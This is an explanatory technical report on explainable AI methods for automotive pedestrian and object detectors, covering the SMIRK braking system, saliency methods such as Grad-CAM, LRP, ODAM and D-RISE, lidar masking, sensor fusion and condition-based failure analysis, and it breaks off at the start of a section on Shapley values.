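# Explainable AI methods in the development of automotive machine learning

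## Perception models in vehicles and what it means to explain them

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of machine-learning research that tries to explain to people why a model produced a particular output. Car makers and their suppliers need such explanations for their perception models, the neural networks that use camera, lidar (laser ranging) or radar data to identify objects, lanes, signs or the state of the driver. Engineers train these networks by adjusting millions of numbers until the outputs match a large set of labelled examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. An explanation method is a procedure for recovering part of that rule in a form that an engineer can read and dispute.

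### From camera image to brake signal

Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians is a good first example because the task is narrow and one such system can be inspected from end to end. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) describes SMIRK, a braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Borg and colleagues released its code, data and safety documents.

In SMIRK, a radar detects an object ahead, and ordinary code calculates the time to collision. If that time is under four seconds, the software passes the latest camera frame, 752 by 480 pixels, to YOLOv5s, a neural network from the widely used YOLO family of detectors. These networks divide the image into a grid. Each cell predicts bounding boxes, which are rectangles around possible objects, and gives each box a class and a confidence score. A clean-up step then removes duplicate boxes, and a threshold (0.448 in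 SMIRK) removes those with low scores. The output lists a class, a score, and four numbers for the box's position and size for each detected object. SMIRK's only class is "pedestrian". If a box remains, another network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules check whether the situation is physically plausible. If both checks pass, the car brakes at full force.

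YOLO detectors detect objects in one pass. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) describes the main alternative, two-stage detectors, which pick out candidate regions and then classify them. Two-stage detectors are more accurate but slower.

Engineers evaluate a detector by comparing each predicted box with the labelled one using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. SMIRK's developers count an IoU of at least 0.5 as a correct detection. A pedestrian with no box is a missed detection. A box that overlaps too little counts as a false positive, even if it is on a real person and braking would be the right response. Because a detector can be wrong in several ways, anyone who asks for an explanation has to specify whether they want to explain a score, the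 position of a box, or the absence of one.

### What developers want to know at each step

Development starts with data collection. Borg and colleagues scripted 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures, systematically varying walking speed, angle and distance. They added 100 scenarios with spheres, cubes and similar shapes that must not trigger the brakes. A team that records real traffic can only capture what happens on the road, and Wörmann and colleagues point out that nobody can sensibly collect footage of a car about to hit someone. They also report a comparison by Hasan and colleagues in which specialised pedestrian detectors performed worse on unfamiliar datasets than general-purpose detectors trained on larger and more varied data. At this stage, developers would like to know which features of the scene accompany pedestrians so regularly that a network could use them as a substitute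 for the pedestrian. Explanations of an earlier model can help them decide what to record next.

The next step is labelling. People usually draw the bounding boxes, whereas SMIRK's simulator generates them with pixel precision, but even these can be wrong. In one frame, a pedestrian is almost out of view and the ground-truth box extends far below the visible arm, probably because of a single stray pixel. The network's smaller box has an IoU of 0.3 and is counted as an error. Explaining what the network responded to in such a frame would help to determine whether the model or the label is wrong.

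During training, software feeds the images to the network in batches, measures the gap between outputs and labels, and adjusts every parameter slightly to narrow the gap. A network that relies on the background can have the same low error as one that relies on the object itself, as long as both cues lead to the same answers on the training images. The most basic task of an explanation method is therefore to show what the network responds to.

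Validation uses images excluded from training. Borg and colleagues kept frames from the same video sequence together so that near-identical images could not appear in both the training and validation data. They also used different human figures for development, internal testing and final verification, and a separate company led the verification. The results show how often the detector fails, but an explanation would also have to identify which kinds of input it fails on and what those inputs have in common.

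Engineers then debug by looking at failures, guessing a cause, changing something and running the tests again. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images proved highly unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for objects nearer than 10 m. A repair like that requires knowing where a component fails, but not why. The cause matters when engineers plan to retrain, because new data aimed at the wrong cause may improve the test score without fixing the fault.

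Before release, the developer has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A large part of this work is the search for triggering conditions, which are circumstances in the driving scene that set off a weakness of the system and can lead to harm. Explanations might help developers find these conditions or show that a repair dealt with them, but they are not a fixed part of the procedure. For example, the safety case for SMIRK rests on 34 documents and data items, and SMIRK's networks produce no explanations of their outputs.

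### Good averages, unreadable networks

SMIRK's test results show how a high average can hide a serious weakness. The detector's recall, the share of pedestrians it found, was 99.86 per cent on 139,526 internal test images. Recall fell to 78.2 per cent for pedestrians partly cut off at the edge of the frame as they entered or left the view. Only 778 images were of this kind, but they accounted for 169 of the 191 missed detections.

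Overall recall is a weighted mean, R = Σ wₖrₖ, where rₖ is the recall in group k and wₖ is that group's share of all pedestrians. The cut-off pedestrians have a weight of about 0.006, so overall recall would still have been 99.4 per cent if the detector had missed every one of them. The project allowed a miss rate of 7 per cent within 50 m. The actual rate was 0.28 per cent, and it could not have exceeded 1.3 per cent even if the detector had missed all 778 cut-off pedestrians. The detector could therefore have met that requirement without detecting anyone stepping into view.

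Borg and colleagues caught the weakness because they had decided in advance to score this group separately. Separate scores may not show the cause of a weakness, however. In the verification data, children account for 4,126 of 4,255 missed detections, nearly all of them more than 80 m away, beyond the range that the performance requirements cover. Distance alone cannot explain these misses, because the detector missed very few adults at any distance. Two plausible causes are that a distant child fills very few pixels and that the development data contained three adult figures and no child, but the scores by group cannot separate them.

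With conventional software, an engineer would now read the source code. This works for parts of SMIRK, such as the time-to-collision formula and the rule that pedestrians must be on the ground. Both are written in Python, so a reviewer can read them and object to them. YOLOv5s has 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters, stored in a file of about 14 megabytes. An engineer can read every parameter, but this doesn't help, because the effect of each one depends on the values of many others. Even a network that behaves as if it followed the rule "if stripes, then pedestrian" has no line of code containing that rule.

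### An invented example: the crossing detector

The following example and its figures are invented. A supplier records its training images in city centres, where 95 per cent of the labelled pedestrians are on zebra crossings. The trained detector finds 99 per cent of pedestrians on crossings and 70 per cent of those elsewhere. The test images come from the same drives and have the same mix, so overall recall is 97.6 per cent and the problem goes unnoticed. On a country road without crossings, the car would miss three in ten pedestrians.

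The network may have come to rely on the stripes. They would then be a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not make it right. The figures do not establish this, because people on crossings also tend to be in full view, side-on to the car and under street lamps, whereas people elsewhere step out from between parked vans. The 70 per cent could come from the missing stripes, the pose, the light or the vans, and each calls for a different remedy.

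A real crash superficially resembles this example. In March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. According to the accident report of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her first as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and as a bicyclist. It never predicted her path correctly. Fortune (2019) quoted the agency's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This was an omission by the system's designers. It is not evidence that a network had learned from its training data to use crossings as a cue, as the invented detector had.

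### Kinds of explanation

Explanations differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as why the model drew no box around a particular woman beside a parked van. A global explanation covers the model's behavior in general, for instance that road markings raise its pedestrian scores. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar et al., 2024) adds a level in between, the cohort, which is a group of inputs such as all the missed detections at night. Developers tend to see local explanations but need global conclusions, and they can easily go wrong when they generalize from a few striking pictures to the whole model.

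Explanation methods also differ in when the explanation enters the design. Post-hoc methods explain a finished model that was not designed to be readable. A built-in, or ante-hoc, explanation is part of the model, as when a traffic-sign classifier first extracts colour and shape and then applies a rule to them. Built-in explanations show more directly how the model produced its output, but developers have to choose the intermediate concepts and often label data for them.

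Access to the network limits which explanation methods can be used. Some methods require its activations and gradients, while others only require changing the input and observing the output. Schinagl and colleagues, whose work the review covers, explain a lidar detector by deleting laser points and recording how the detections change. A manufacturer that buys a camera unit with sealed software can do little beyond similar tests on the camera's input.

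The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness causes the most trouble. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful to the degree that it describes what the model computes. Suppose a method marks the pedestrian's legs and torso in every picture from the crossing detector. Engineers will find this convincing because they would have looked there themselves. If the network actually depends on the stripes of the crossing, the explanation is wrong, and it does more harm than having no explanation because the engineers will stop looking for the real cause. A map that marks the asphalt may be accurate even though it looks absurd. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that attention weights, the numbers some networks use to set how much each part of the input contributes to the next step, can also be plausible without being faithful. These weights are often part of the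 model from the start, so an explanation that is built into a model isn't necessarily faithful.

### What researchers had explained by 2023

The same review is the best record of where research effort has gone. It sorts 84 publications, selected from a September 2023 search of three literature databases, by type of method and by driving task. Perception is the task described above, planning and prediction covers what other road users will do and where the car should go, and control turns the plan into steering and braking. An end-to-end model replaces most of this chain with a single network. Counting the entries in the review's summary tables gives the following distribution.

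| Type of method | Perception | Planning and prediction | Control | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable by design | 7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Readable monitor that checks the main model's output | 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Auxiliary explanation, produced alongside the output | 10 | 7 | 0 | 18 |

Five further works use readable algorithms to generate test scenarios. In perception, most auxiliary explanations are saliency maps, which score each part of an input by its importance for one output, and most are for camera images. Kuznietsov and colleagues found lidar and combinations of sensors "highly unexplored" by comparison. In the end-to-end column, 18 of the 20 entries are of the type they consider least likely to reveal enough about a decision to improve safety. Only seven of the 80 works in the table include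 tests of their explanations on people, and none of those seven are in the auxiliary group.

That picture is now three years old, and the models have changed since. Many newer detectors are transformers, networks built around attention, which can relate any part of an image to any other. They provide a ready-made map of attention weights, with the weakness just described. Systems also merge camera, lidar and radar data inside the network, whereas SMIRK uses its camera only after a radar alert. A saliency map over the camera image is then at best a partial explanation, since the evidence for a pedestrian may have come from the lidar.

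Explanation research has extended to end-to-end driving, as in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026). Some driving models now also output their reasoning in words. *Output Type Before Quality* (2026), which proposes criteria for admitting explanations into safety arguments, cites work by Priyadershi and Frtunikj on how fragile that reasoning becomes when the sensor data are disturbed.

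If an end-to-end design replaced the crossing detector, the symptom would be a planned speed that stays at 50 km/h while someone walks into the road, rather than a missing box. The developer would first have to establish whether the network failed to detect the person or detected her but planned badly. Some end-to-end models help with this by outputting a map of the objects around the car as an intermediate result. But Kuznietsov and colleagues caution that such a map cannot directly explain the decision, because a pedestrian may appear on it without having influenced the plan.

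## Saliency maps for object detectors

Most auxiliary explanations for perception models are saliency maps, but the "importance" they show can mean several things. A region may count as important because slightly changing its pixels would change the output, because it accounts for a large share of the output score, or because the output tends to stay the same as long as the region is visible. Each kind of importance is calculated differently, and the resulting maps may differ.

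Researchers developed saliency methods for image classifiers, which output one list of class scores per image. A detector outputs many boxes with several numbers each, and much of the work since then has adapted the methods to this kind of output.

### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The gradient of a score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel's value changes slightly. Training software already computes gradients by working backwards from the output, so the simplest saliency map takes very little extra computation. The developer takes the score y for "pedestrian", computes ∂y/∂x for every pixel x, and colours each pixel by the size of the result. These maps are detailed but noisy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) also point out in *Grad-CAM* that pixel-level maps for different classes look nearly identical, as the "cat" and "dog" maps do for their picture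 of both animals.

Grad-CAM moves the calculation from the pixels to the last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. One feature map might respond to legs and another to stripes. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over all Z positions in feature map Aₖ, which gives one importance weight per feature map:

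αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j)

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative results to zero:

L(i,j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i,j))

If the stripe map has a large positive weight, the saliency map highlights the crossing. The calculation takes one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. The result is as coarse as the feature maps, which measured 14 by 14 in two of the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used. Software then enlarges this grid to fit the image, so the smooth outlines of the coloured areas carry no information.

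Grad-CAM suits a model that outputs a single score per picture. *Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents* (Karim, Li and Qin, 2021) applies it to a network that estimates the probability of a crash from dashcam video. The network anticipated crashes 4.57 seconds ahead on average, with an average precision of 94.02 per cent. To check the maps, Karim and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 volunteers as they watched 100 of the test videos. Saliency where the volunteers looked was 1.23 standard deviations above the map's average. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but little evidence that they are faithful, since a network can rely on things that drivers ignore.

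### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score among the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the score f(x) as the "relevance" of the output neuron and pass it back one layer at a time, on the condition that the total stays the same:

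f(x) = … = Σ R⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Σ R⁽ˡ⁾ = … = Σ R⁽¹⁾

The last sum runs over the pixels. At each step, the relevance Rₖ of a neuron k goes to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k. The relevance of neuron i is the sum of the relevance it receives.

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 0.9. Its inputs are 3 from a neuron that responds to legs, 1 from a neuron that responds to stripes, and −1 from a neuron that responds to parked vans. The inputs add up to 3, so dividing the relevance in proportion gives 0.9 to the legs, 0.3 to the stripes and −0.3 to the van, which still adds up to 0.9. Negative relevance marks evidence against a pedestrian. Grad-CAM discards this information when it sets negative values to zero.

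The rule becomes unstable when the inputs nearly cancel. If the van's input were −3.9, the inputs would add up to 0.1 and the legs would get a relevance of 27. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that the rule needs adapting for a denominator of zero. The variant in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) counts only positive weights. In the example, this gives the legs 0.675, the stripes 0.225 and the van nothing. These values are stable, but the variant ignores the evidence against a pedestrian.

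The choice of rule therefore changes the map, and the requirement that relevance add up to the score doesn't determine which rule is right. Bach and colleagues describe a rule that preserves the total but gives every input the same sign, so the map can't show that any part of a picture counts against the answer. LRP is also laborious to maintain because someone has to write a propagation rule for each new type of layer.

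### Choosing a box and a score

To compute a saliency map for a classifier, the developer picks a class and starts from its score. With a detector, the developer also has to pick a box and one of its numbers, such as its class score, the position of its right edge, or its objectness, a score that some detectors give for the presence of any object. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) starts LRP from the class score of one chosen box, so each box gets its own map.

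Grad-CAM is harder to adapt to object detectors. It averages the gradient over all positions, which discards the location of the chosen box. A feature map that responds to legs does so for every pedestrian in the image, and the single weight αₖ highlights all of their legs. The map for one pedestrian in a group then marks the whole group.

Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, solve this by keeping a separate weight for each position:

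H(i,j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ(i,j)Aₖ(i,j))

The weight wₖ(i,j) is the gradient at that position after some smoothing. Zhao and Chan tested ODAM on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The brightest point of the map lay inside the object's labelled box for 91.9 per cent of objects with ODAM and 26.7 per cent with Grad-CAM.

They also computed maps for box coordinates. The class score maps tended to highlight the centre of the object, while the coordinate maps highlighted its extent. Different detectors relied on different regions of the same person or dog, even when all of them detected it with high confidence. A map from one detector therefore can't be relied on to explain another, which matters when a developer switches networks halfway through a project.

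There are two reasons to be careful with the 91.9 per cent figure. Zhao and Chan explained only objects that the detector had located almost perfectly, with an IoU above 0.9, whereas engineers mostly want maps for objects the detector got wrong. The test also counts a map as a failure if its brightest point is outside the object's box. If the crossing detector relies on stripes beside the pedestrian's feet, a map that correctly shows this may fail.

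*You Only Explain Once* (2023) requires the explanation for each object to lie within the box that the detector drew. This seems like the wrong constraint for a developer looking for spurious cues in the background, because the method cannot show any cue outside the box.

### Hiding parts of the image with D-RISE

Masking methods need no gradients. They hide parts of the input, run the model again and record what happens to the output. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, introduced D-RISE, which does this for detectors in four steps:

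1. The program fills thousands of small grids, usually 16 by 16 cells, with ones and zeros at random. It enlarges each grid to cover the picture, softening the edges, and shifts it by a random amount so that the cell borders fall somewhere new each time.
2. It multiplies the picture by each mask Mᵢ, which blanks out the cells with zeros, and runs the detector on the result. It keeps all the boxes the detector proposes, including those that the detector would normally discard.
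3. It compares each proposed box j with the target box t, the one to explain, and keeps the score of the best match as the weight wᵢ of the mask.
4. It adds up the masks, each multiplied by its weight: H = Σᵢ wᵢMᵢ.

The match score in the third step is a product of three factors:

s(t,j) = IoU(Lₜ,Lⱼ) · cos(Pₜ,Pⱼ) · Oⱼ

IoU measures how much the two boxes overlap. The cosine compares their lists of class probabilities and is 1 if the lists have the same proportions. Oⱼ is the proposed box's objectness score, which is omitted for detectors that don't have one. Because the factors are multiplied, a box scores low if either its location or its class is wrong.

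D-RISE needs only the detector's inputs and outputs. But its comparison also uses the proposals that the detector discards, so a sealed camera unit that outputs only its final boxes provides less data for the method.

### Four masks and a zebra crossing

Suppose the invented crossing detector finds a pedestrian on a zebra crossing, and we use four masks instead of thousands. The masks reveal the person (match score 0.6), the person and the crossing (0.9), the crossing (0.3), and the sky (0). D-RISE adds up the scores for each region, which gives 1.5 for the person, 1.2 for the crossing and 0 for the sky. The person and the crossing are each visible in two masks, so their average scores are 0.75 and 0.6. With thousands of random masks, every pixel is visible about equally often, so dividing by the number of masks that reveal it would hardly change the relative scores.

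An average of 0.6 is high for something that is not part of a pedestrian. The result from the mask that reveals only the crossing is more suspicious, because the detector proposed a box roughly where the person was even though the person was hidden. The detector may be using the stripes as a spurious cue.

However, the averages overstate the crossing's share, because one of the two masks that reveal it also reveals the person. Adding the crossing to the person raises the score by 0.3, while adding the person to the crossing raises it by 0.6. The crossing therefore contributes half as much as the person, not four-fifths as much, as the averages suggest. The zero for the sky is also misleading, because it comes from a mask that reveals only the sky. If the sky does not affect the detector's score, the scores for all eight combinations of the three regions follow from the four above, and their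 mean is 0.45.

| Region | Average over the four masks | Average over all eight combinations | Difference from the overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.75 | 0.75 | +0.30 |
| Crossing | 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.15 |
| Sky | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

With balanced masks, an irrelevant region has a value equal to the overall mean. Only differences from that mean are informative, and those for the person and the crossing have the correct ratio of two to one. A developer who reads the raw colours of a D-RISE map as percentages will overrate the background.

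The factors of the match score are also worth examining separately. The person alone may have scored 0.6 because the detector's class confidence was lower, or because confidence was high but the box had an IoU of only 0.6. In the second case, the stripes help the detector place the lower edge of the box, which is much less worrying than if it needed them to recognise people.

If "pedestrian" is the detector's only class, as in SMIRK, the cosine in the formula is always 1 and has no effect. Zhao and Chan found a similar problem on CrowdHuman, a collection of crowd photographs with people as the only class. The brightest point of a D-RISE map fell inside the right box for only 1.5 per cent of objects in CrowdHuman, compared with 82.6 per cent in COCO. They attribute this to the lack of information in the class probabilities. An obvious fix for a pedestrian detector would be to replace the cosine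 with the detector's confidence in the class.

### Error analysis and planted biases

Petsiuk and colleagues used D-RISE on two detectors of different designs, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, both trained on COCO. To study an error, they made one saliency map for the detector's box and another for the correct box, then subtracted one from the other. In one image, the detector had drawn too large a box around an umbrella, and the difference highlighted the handle. In another, it had labelled a television as a microwave, and the difference highlighted the surroundings.

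They also cropped and averaged the maps of all detected objects in each class. For people, the upper body mattered most. For sinks, the area above the sink was surprisingly bright. The labels do not include the tap as part of the sink, but taps nearly always appear above sinks, so the detector had learned to use them. Crossings are related to pedestrians in much the same way, except that pedestrians often appear without a crossing.

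Nobody knows for certain what the detector relied on in these cases, so Petsiuk and colleagues also built a detector with a known fault. They placed a coloured dot on a top corner of every box around a fire hydrant or stop sign in the training images, then trained YOLOv3 on those images. On unaltered test images, its average precision was 10.96 per cent lower for hydrants and 12.69 per cent lower for stop signs than with normal training, but it did not fall for other classes.

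They then moved the dot around in test pictures. A dot placed away from any hydrant could make the detector report a hydrant where there was only background, and the D-RISE map for this false detection highlighted the dot. In another picture, the detector mistook a hydrant for a bottle, and the map highlighted the top of the hydrant, which resembles a bottle top. The average map for hydrants also had a bright spot in the top left corner, where the dots had been in the training pictures.

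This is good evidence that D-RISE can find a spurious cue, but this cue was easy to find. A dot is small and sharp-edged, always appears in the same place, and is not part of another object. A pedestrian crossing runs under the pedestrian's feet and far beyond the box, its position changes with the camera angle, and the masks' coarse cells often cover feet and stripes together. Petsiuk and colleagues also knew what they were looking for, and they describe their analysis as retrospective. A developer without that knowledge might see a bright patch around the feet and not suspect the crossing.

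### When the model reports nothing

A pedestrian detector's most dangerous error is usually a missed detection, which leaves the developer with no output to explain. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that gradient methods fail in this case because there is no detection from which to compute a gradient.

D-RISE can also explain a missed detection because the target box need not come from the detector. The developer takes the labelled box of the missed person and sets its class to "pedestrian" with probability 1, and D-RISE compares every proposal with this target. In one image, the detector had missed a backpack, but the map still marked its straps. Petsiuk and colleagues interpret such a map as a sign that the network responds to the right features and that the failure occurred later, for example in the step that removes duplicate boxes. If the map marks nothing relevant, they suspect that the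 network never learned the features it needs.

Reading a map this way requires checking the scores behind the colours. Suppose the match scores for a woman the detector missed average 0.05 overall and 0.07 when the random masks leave her legs visible. Software that stretches every map to the full colour range will show her legs as bright, and the map will look as convincing as one in which the score rises from 0.45 to 0.75. But with scores as low as 0.05 and 0.07, the pattern may be noise from the masks.

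In many detectors, a gradient is available even for an object the detector missed. A YOLO-type network computes a score for every grid cell, whether or not the score passes the threshold. SMIRK discards boxes that score below 0.448, but a box that scores 0.40 still has a gradient, so an engineer can start ODAM or LRP from the best candidate box that overlaps the missed person. This works less well for two-stage detectors, where the first stage may never have selected the region. It does not help with any detector if non-maximum suppression or the threshold caused the miss, because the gradient shows only what influenced the score.

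For a missed detection, the developer often wants to know what lowered the score. Grad-CAM and ODAM cannot show this because both set negative values to zero. Signed LRP and masking can. If the match score for the woman rises whenever the parked van beside her is hidden, the van's part of the D-RISE map falls below the overall mean. A standard colour scale will show that part in the same deep blue as background that has no effect on the score, so the developer has to subtract the mean before plotting the map.

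### The cost of masking

Masking is slow. With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per picture for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN on a fast graphics processor of the time. One set of runs covers all the boxes in a picture, though, because the program can compare the same proposals with each target. Zhao and Chan report that ODAM takes about 2 milliseconds per box, compared with roughly three minutes for D-RISE on the same detector.

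At 70 seconds per map, masking would take under four hours to produce maps for the 191 missed detections in SMIRK's internal test. Maps for all 139,526 test images would take 113 days on one processor. Gradients, at 2 milliseconds per map, would cover the same images in less than five minutes, not counting the detector's own running time. Masking is therefore practical for a list of known failures, but a team that wants to search a whole dataset for something odd will probably use gradients. The masking runs are independent of one another, so more processors shorten the wait in proportion.

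Using fewer masks would also save time but make the map noisier. A finer grid needs more masks for the same precision, so when Petsiuk and colleagues used grids of 30 by 30 cells to show smaller details, the maps had more speckles. This is a problem for driving, where a distant pedestrian may be smaller than one cell of a coarse grid.

### Lidar

A lidar scan is a cloud of points, each with three coordinates and a reflection strength. In *OccAM's Laser*, Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues (2022) adapted masking to such data. They considered gradients difficult or infeasible to compute for many lidar detectors, because the designs are complex and some preprocessing steps have no gradient.

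Deleting points one at a time would require an enormous number of runs, so the program divides space into cubes with 20 cm edges and keeps or deletes all the points in a cube together. It rotates and shifts the cubes at random before each run. A car 10 m away fills about four times as many cubes as one 50 m away, so a deletion rate that barely affects the near car erases the far one. If the detector finds a car in every run or in none, the runs don't show which points matter. The program therefore keeps each cube with a probability that increases with distance and equals 0.15 at 25 m.

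The match score is the detector's confidence multiplied by separate terms for the box's position, size and orientation. It is zero if the box is of another class or does not overlap the target. The position term falls to zero when the box centres are a metre apart. A point's importance is the average score of the runs that included it. Analysing one scan from KITTI, a public driving dataset, took 3,000 runs and about 50 seconds.

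The outline of the head and shoulders mattered most for detecting pedestrians in all the detectors that Schinagl and colleagues examined. For cars, the most important parts varied by detector. PointPillars, which groups the points into vertical columns, relied heavily on licence plates, which reflect the laser strongly. SECOND, which groups them into small cubes, relied less on plates and more on the roof pillars beside the windscreen. When Schinagl and colleagues trained PointPillars without the reflection values, it relied more on the edges of the car. The maps also helped explain some false detections. PointPillars mistook a trailer for a car because of its licence plate, and a dumpster because its upper rear edge resembled a roof rail.

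The surroundings also affected detection. When Schinagl and colleagues removed every point inside the boxes, the detector's scores still did not drop to zero. In some scenes PointPillars detected objects in boxes that contained no points at all, and the maps attributed these detections to distinctive gaps in the points on the ground. A solid object leaves such a gap by blocking the laser, so the gap is real evidence of an object, but something else can leave a similar one. Deleting points also creates new gaps, which may account for some of the measured effect.

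*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) shows that gradients can be used with at least some lidar detectors. It adapts Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, and combines the maps from many scenes. For cars 5 to 8 m away, PointPillars tended to depend most on the left corner, and SECOND on an L-shaped area. The two studies used different methods and marked different parts of a car, but in both, the map for the same object differed between detectors.

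### Transformers, several cameras and fused sensors

Detectors of the DETR family are transformers that output a fixed number of candidate boxes. Through attention, they can draw evidence for a pedestrian from far outside the box. Zhao and Chan applied ODAM to DETR using the feature maps of the convolutional network that feeds it. *EIVE* (2026) presents a method designed for the DETR family and tests it on five such detectors with COCO, and on two of them with street scenes from Cityscapes and low-light pictures from ExDark. The tests delete or insert pixels in order of importance and measure the change in class confidence and box IoU. The method outperformed the others overall on these measures and remained strong in low light, which is encouraging for night driving. *EIVE* also notes that masking methods tend to mark broader areas around the object. If a detector relies on a spurious cue,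 some of that surrounding area may be correctly marked.

Many vehicles carry cameras on all sides, and newer detectors combine the images before predicting bounding boxes. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) extends saliency maps to these detectors. A developer has to examine all the images for each object, because a pedestrian at the edge of the front camera's view may also appear in the side camera's.

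Saliency maps are harder to interpret when a detector fuses sensors, because the sensors can be redundant. For example, a detector might give a pedestrian a score of 0.90 with camera and lidar together, 0.90 with the camera alone, 0.85 with the lidar alone, and 0 with neither. Hiding the pedestrian in the camera image lowers the score by only 0.05, and deleting the pedestrian's lidar points does not lower it at all. Both saliency maps will look almost blank, even though either sensor alone would have been enough. To detect this redundancy, the developer has to also hide the pedestrian from both sensors at once and compare all four cases.

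In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) examined how sensors complement each other across 0.4 million labelled objects from three driving datasets. They recorded which sensors detected each object and calculated how much features of the object and scene accounted for this at each range of distance. The camera alone detected 16.8 per cent of traffic cones, nearly six times the share for trucks. Camera-only detections were most common between 10 and 30 m, a range that designers usually leave to lidar. Objects behind the vehicle depended more on lidar than those in front.

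These statistics describe groups of objects, so they cannot show what a fused network used to detect a particular pedestrian. A developer can still use them to judge when a blank camera map is suspicious. For an object behind the vehicle, the detection may well have come mainly from the lidar, but for a traffic cone 20 m ahead, it is worth checking whether the lidar contributed anything.

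## Attribution and surrogate models over driving conditions

A developer with saliency maps of 200 missed pedestrians still has to work out what the images have in common. The developer can instead record the driving conditions in every test frame, such as darkness, occlusion, distance, weather and the pedestrian's pose, and note whether the detector missed anyone. A simple surrogate model is then fitted to predict the misses from these conditions, and the developer examines which conditions its predictions depend on.

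Engineers can compare the result directly with the conditions the car has to handle. But the surrogate uses only the recorded conditions, not the image. If nobody recorded whether each pedestrian was on a crossing, no surrogate can show that the hypothetical crossing detector depends on the stripes.

### Recording conditions and failures

In a simulator, developers know the driving conditions because they set them. Public driving datasets label a few conditions, such as occlusion, and developers have to add the rest. *GH-ESD* (2025) labels each object by its distance, how much of it is visible, and whether it is a real object or only a picture, a reflection or something on a screen. *HiBug2* (2025) sorts conditions into those of the object, the background and the whole scene. It also separates errors caused by the training data, such as rare cases and spurious cues, from errors caused by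 the difficulty of the task, such as occlusion and small size. More data may well fix the first kind of error, but it will help less when, for example, a pedestrian is almost completely hidden.

Because labelling by hand is expensive, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) labelled pedestrians with CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. They cropped the image to each pedestrian, had CLIP choose between descriptions such as "adult" and "young", and checked 60 samples per label by hand. On the driving dataset BDD100k, CLIP recognised only about 30 per cent of the brightly dressed pedestrians, and about 31 per cent of the people it labelled young were not young.

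Wrong labels usually make a weakness look smaller than it is. Suppose a detector misses 40 per cent of children and 5 per cent of adults. If 20 per cent of the "children" are really adults and 10 per cent of the "adults" are really children, the miss rates come out as 33 and 8.5 per cent. Gannamaneni and colleagues reverse this mixing with the formula

true rate = [p(e|C)·q + p(e|¬C)·(p − 1)] / (p + q − 1)

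where p(e|C) and p(e|¬C) are the observed error rates for the two labels, and p and q are the shares of those labels that are correct. In the example, this gives (0.33 · 0.9 − 0.085 · 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.40. When the labels are no better than guessing, the denominator is close to zero, and the program discards the result.

The formula assumes that the detector misses correctly labelled and mislabelled children equally often. This is doubtful, because a blurred child in the dark is hard for both CLIP and the detector to recognise. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the assumption doesn't always hold. They tested the correction on celebrity portraits with true labels, using a classifier that had to recognise a person. For women wearing hats, the true error rate was 69 per cent, the uncorrected estimate was 38 and the corrected one was 61. For people with hats and no beards, the corrected estimate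 was too high, at 69 per cent compared with a true rate of 51.

The developer also has to define a failure. *LFA* (2026) counts a frame as a failure if any labelled object has no matching detection, because a score averaged over classes can hide individual misses. This definition suits a warning system but distorts a ranking of conditions. If a detector misses each pedestrian with a probability of 5 per cent, independently of the others, a frame with 20 pedestrians counts as a failure 64 per cent of the time. Crowds would then appear to cause failures, even though the detector is no more likely to miss each pedestrian in a crowd. Recording the outcome for each pedestrian avoids this.

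### Dividing a miss rate with Shapley values

Suppose a detector misses 5 per cent of pedestrians under normal conditions, 15 per cent in darkness, 25 per cent when they are partly occluded, and 55 per cent when both apply. Darkness alone adds 10 points and occlusion alone adds 20, but together they add 50. The remaining 20 points come from the combination, and it isn't obvious how to divide them between the two conditions.

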